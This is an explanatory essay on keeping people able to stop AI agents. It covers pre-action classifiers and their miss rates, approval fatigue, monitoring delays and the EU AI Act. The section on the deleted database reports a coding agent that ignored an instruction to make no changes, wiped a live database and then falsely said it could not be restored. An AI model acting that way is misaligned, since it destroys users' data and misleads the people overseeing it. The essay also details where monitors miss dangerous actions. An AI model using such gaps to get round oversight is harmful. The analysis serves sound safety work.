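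Few actions seem to need the strictest treatment. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person who approved only those would see far fewer requests than one who approved everything, but how many fewer depends on how accurately the actions are sorted. If a program flagged all eight irreversible actions in 1,000 but also 5% of the others, the person would get about 58 requests, about 50 of them unnecessary. The rate of irreversible actions also varies widely between agents. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that answers customers' emails would do something irreversible much more often.

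### Snapshots and undo

A developer can also make more actions reversible by taking a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a system's state, such as its files or database, before the agent acts. If the action turns out badly, a program restores the copy.

Restoring a snapshot reverses only changes to what the snapshot contains. Restoring a database doesn't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Sometimes a second action can compensate for the first, as a refund does for a mistaken charge, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Restoring can also destroy good work. If a shop returns to a snapshot from an hour ago, it loses every order placed since then. A snapshot is also little use if the agent has permission to delete it.

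A delay before an action becomes final also gives a person or a slower monitor time to cancel it. A mail program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for a week. Meanwhile, the agent carries on as if the action were complete.

### Checking an action before it runs

The classifier in auto mode is another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the reasoning so that it could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Including both the reasoning and the tool results also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised the action. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of development in a code project).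 The agent found matching branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

The check has two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no without reasoning and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with written reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

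| | Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent.

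False alarms do less harm here than in a monitor that halts the run. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, each independently, it will block at least one in about a third of runs with 100 harmless actions (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). But the agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to continue. The program stops the agent and asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a similar classifier, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in this mode.

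### Stricter thresholds for destructive actions

The more harm an action could do, the lower the risk that justifies intervening. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that retry a failed task. It scores how far each action departs in meaning from the task and the guidance the agent has received. It flags destructive actions as possible drift above 0.35, most other actions above 0.50, and information gathering above 0.55. A second model then checks the high-risk cases.

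When a tool returns a result, the program uses a running average of the scores, so that one exploratory step does not trigger a correction. Suppose the newest score has a weight of 0.3, and the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 and stays there. The average passes the threshold for destructive actions at the second step, the default threshold at the fourth and the information-gathering threshold at the sixth.

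Even the strictest threshold cannot stop a single destructive call, because this check runs after the tool has executed and can only steer what the agent does next. To prevent the call, a developer would have to apply the threshold before execution and without the averaging.

Strictness can also hinder an agent when the task requires a destructive action, such as closing a customer's account. On 83 simulated banking tasks that an agent built on Qwen3.7-max had failed, Zhao and colleagues compared guidance before each retry with the same guidance plus interventions during it. Adding interventions led to success on 13 tasks that guidance alone had not fixed, but to failure on three that it had. The program intervened an average of 29.3 times per task in those three, compared with 11.3 times in the 13. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings around a required action can make an agent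 plan again instead of carrying it out. Three tasks are too few to establish this, but it would be a predictable effect of guarding a step that the task requires.

### Seconds against minutes

An alarm that reaches a person can prevent permanent damage only if

detection delay + response time < time until the effect is permanent

A check before execution avoids this race because the action waits for the check. The table shows what happens without one, assuming an agent that acts every five seconds and a delete command that finishes in two. The last row uses the time limits for OpenAI's internal monitoring described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring system. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish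 within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

| Safeguard | When it takes effect | Further actions by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before execution | Before the command runs | 0 | Nothing deleted |
| Alarm after 1 second, and a person at the screen reacts in 3 | 4 seconds | 0 | Data already gone |
| Alarm after 1 second, and a person reads the log for 2 minutes | About 2 minutes | 24 | Data already gone |
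| Alert and pause at OpenAI's limits | 1 hour | 720 | Data already gone |

The slower safeguards can still matter a great deal. If the agent goes on to delete other databases, stopping it after two minutes is much better than stopping it after an hour. If the storage service keeps deleted data for a week, any of them would leave time to restore it.

The three seconds in the second row come from research on how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car after an alarm. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average, though averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to about 20 seconds.

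These figures are close to a lower limit for someone supervising an agent. The driver is already in the seat and has only a few familiar responses to choose from, while a person supervising an agent may be in another room and has to read what the agent did before judging whether anything is wrong. Taking the wheel also doesn't show that the driver responded well. But a program can usually pause an agent instantly and leave it paused while a person thinks, whereas a car on a motorway keeps moving. An automatic pause therefore makes a person's slowness much less dangerous, although each false alarm still holds up the work.

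People have little time to step in while a coding agent works. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic, so someone who looks away for a minute can miss an entire typical turn. The longest turns have grown, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Agents also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and in one sample 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These pauses give the user as long as they need to decide, but they happen only when the model recognises that it should ask.

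### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve every action also removes the need to interrupt the AI in time, but people can stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic describes as approval fatigue. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests.

The 93% approval rate is weak evidence of this, because a perfectly careful user would accept 98% of requests if only 2% deserved refusal. A direct test, which Anthropic does not report, would insert known dangerous requests among ordinary ones and count how many of those people approved early and late in a long session.

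Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, and experienced users do interrupt more often. But the figures would look much the same if people had grown tired of approving actions, or if those who dislike approving them were the ones who kept using the product.

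People are also less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers' agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. As the number of steps grows, approving each one becomes less practical, and an early mistake can affect more of the later work.

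Anthropic's answer is to let the classifier handle routine approvals in auto mode. It acknowledges that someone who carefully reviews every action may be safer without auto mode, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems. The classifier stops 83% of dangerous requests, so it helps a user who would have caught only half of them but leaves one who would have caught nine in ten worse off. This trade-off now affects many more people because, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

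### When deployed monitors act

Developers use the word "monitoring" for systems that intervene at quite different moments.

| System | When it checks | What it does about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's action classifier | Before the action | Blocks it and lets the agent try another way |
| Auto mode's scan for hostile instructions | After a tool runs, before the agent reads the result | Adds a warning |
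| Cursor's classifier | Before the action | Blocks it and explains why |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | While the model keeps working | Alerts staff, who can stop the work |

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers that run before people respond: probes on activations, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The stated aim is to let people intervene before an incident escalates, so the system is designed to limit harm from activity that has already begun, rather than to hold each action for approval.

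In August, OpenAI said the probes run on every token the model generates and pass possible concerns to slower, more thorough checks. It said this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. For the most serious alerts, uncertainty after 30 minutes leads to a pause, so staff do not have to prove that something is wrong. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a parallel system covered all outside use of that model with tools.

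For irreversible actions, OpenAI relies more on limiting what a model can reach. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI began to require stronger isolation for any research that runs code written by a model. It also designed its network controls so that a single breach would not open a path to the internet. These limits apply before an action and do not depend on anyone noticing it.

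Monitoring a whole run can reveal problems that checks on single actions miss, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something the user would not have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused internal access, then added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

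### A deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it by rolling the database back.

The existing instruction to make no changes failed because nothing enforced it. An alarm after the command would have been too late to prevent the deletion, however quickly Lemkin responded. A request for approval would have come in time but might not have helped. The command was routinely used to update a database's structure, and nothing in its name indicated deletion. Someone used to approving such commands could easily have approved this one, so a useful request would have had to state that the command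 would erase the live records.

A classifier like Anthropic's would have had Lemkin's instruction in its input and might have blocked the command for conflicting with it. But its input would not have included the results of the agent's earlier commands, so it might not have detected that the command would reach live data.

The surest protection was to give the agent access only to a test copy of the database. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of test and live databases. With that separation, the agent could have made the same mistake without touching the live records, and no person or monitor would have had to catch it in time.

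The recovery also shows why people should not rely on an agent's account of what can be undone. If Lemkin had believed the agent, a recoverable loss might have become permanent. More generally, a stop or a rollback should work whether or not the model cooperates.

### The legal duty to allow a halt

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output, a problem similar to approval fatigue.

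An agent needs to stop in a safe state because stopping at an arbitrary moment can do harm. If an agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database, a sudden halt may leave neither copy usable. Many databases avoid this with transactions, which either complete a whole group of changes or make none of them. An agent that also sends messages and places orders has no such general mechanism, so its developer has to decide in advance where it can safely stop.

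Article 14 sets no maximum response time, so a stop button could comply with the law and still be useless against a command that finishes in two seconds. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, or as safety components of regulated products. It would usually not cover an ordinary coding agent.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move these dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

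For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match before the operator acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.
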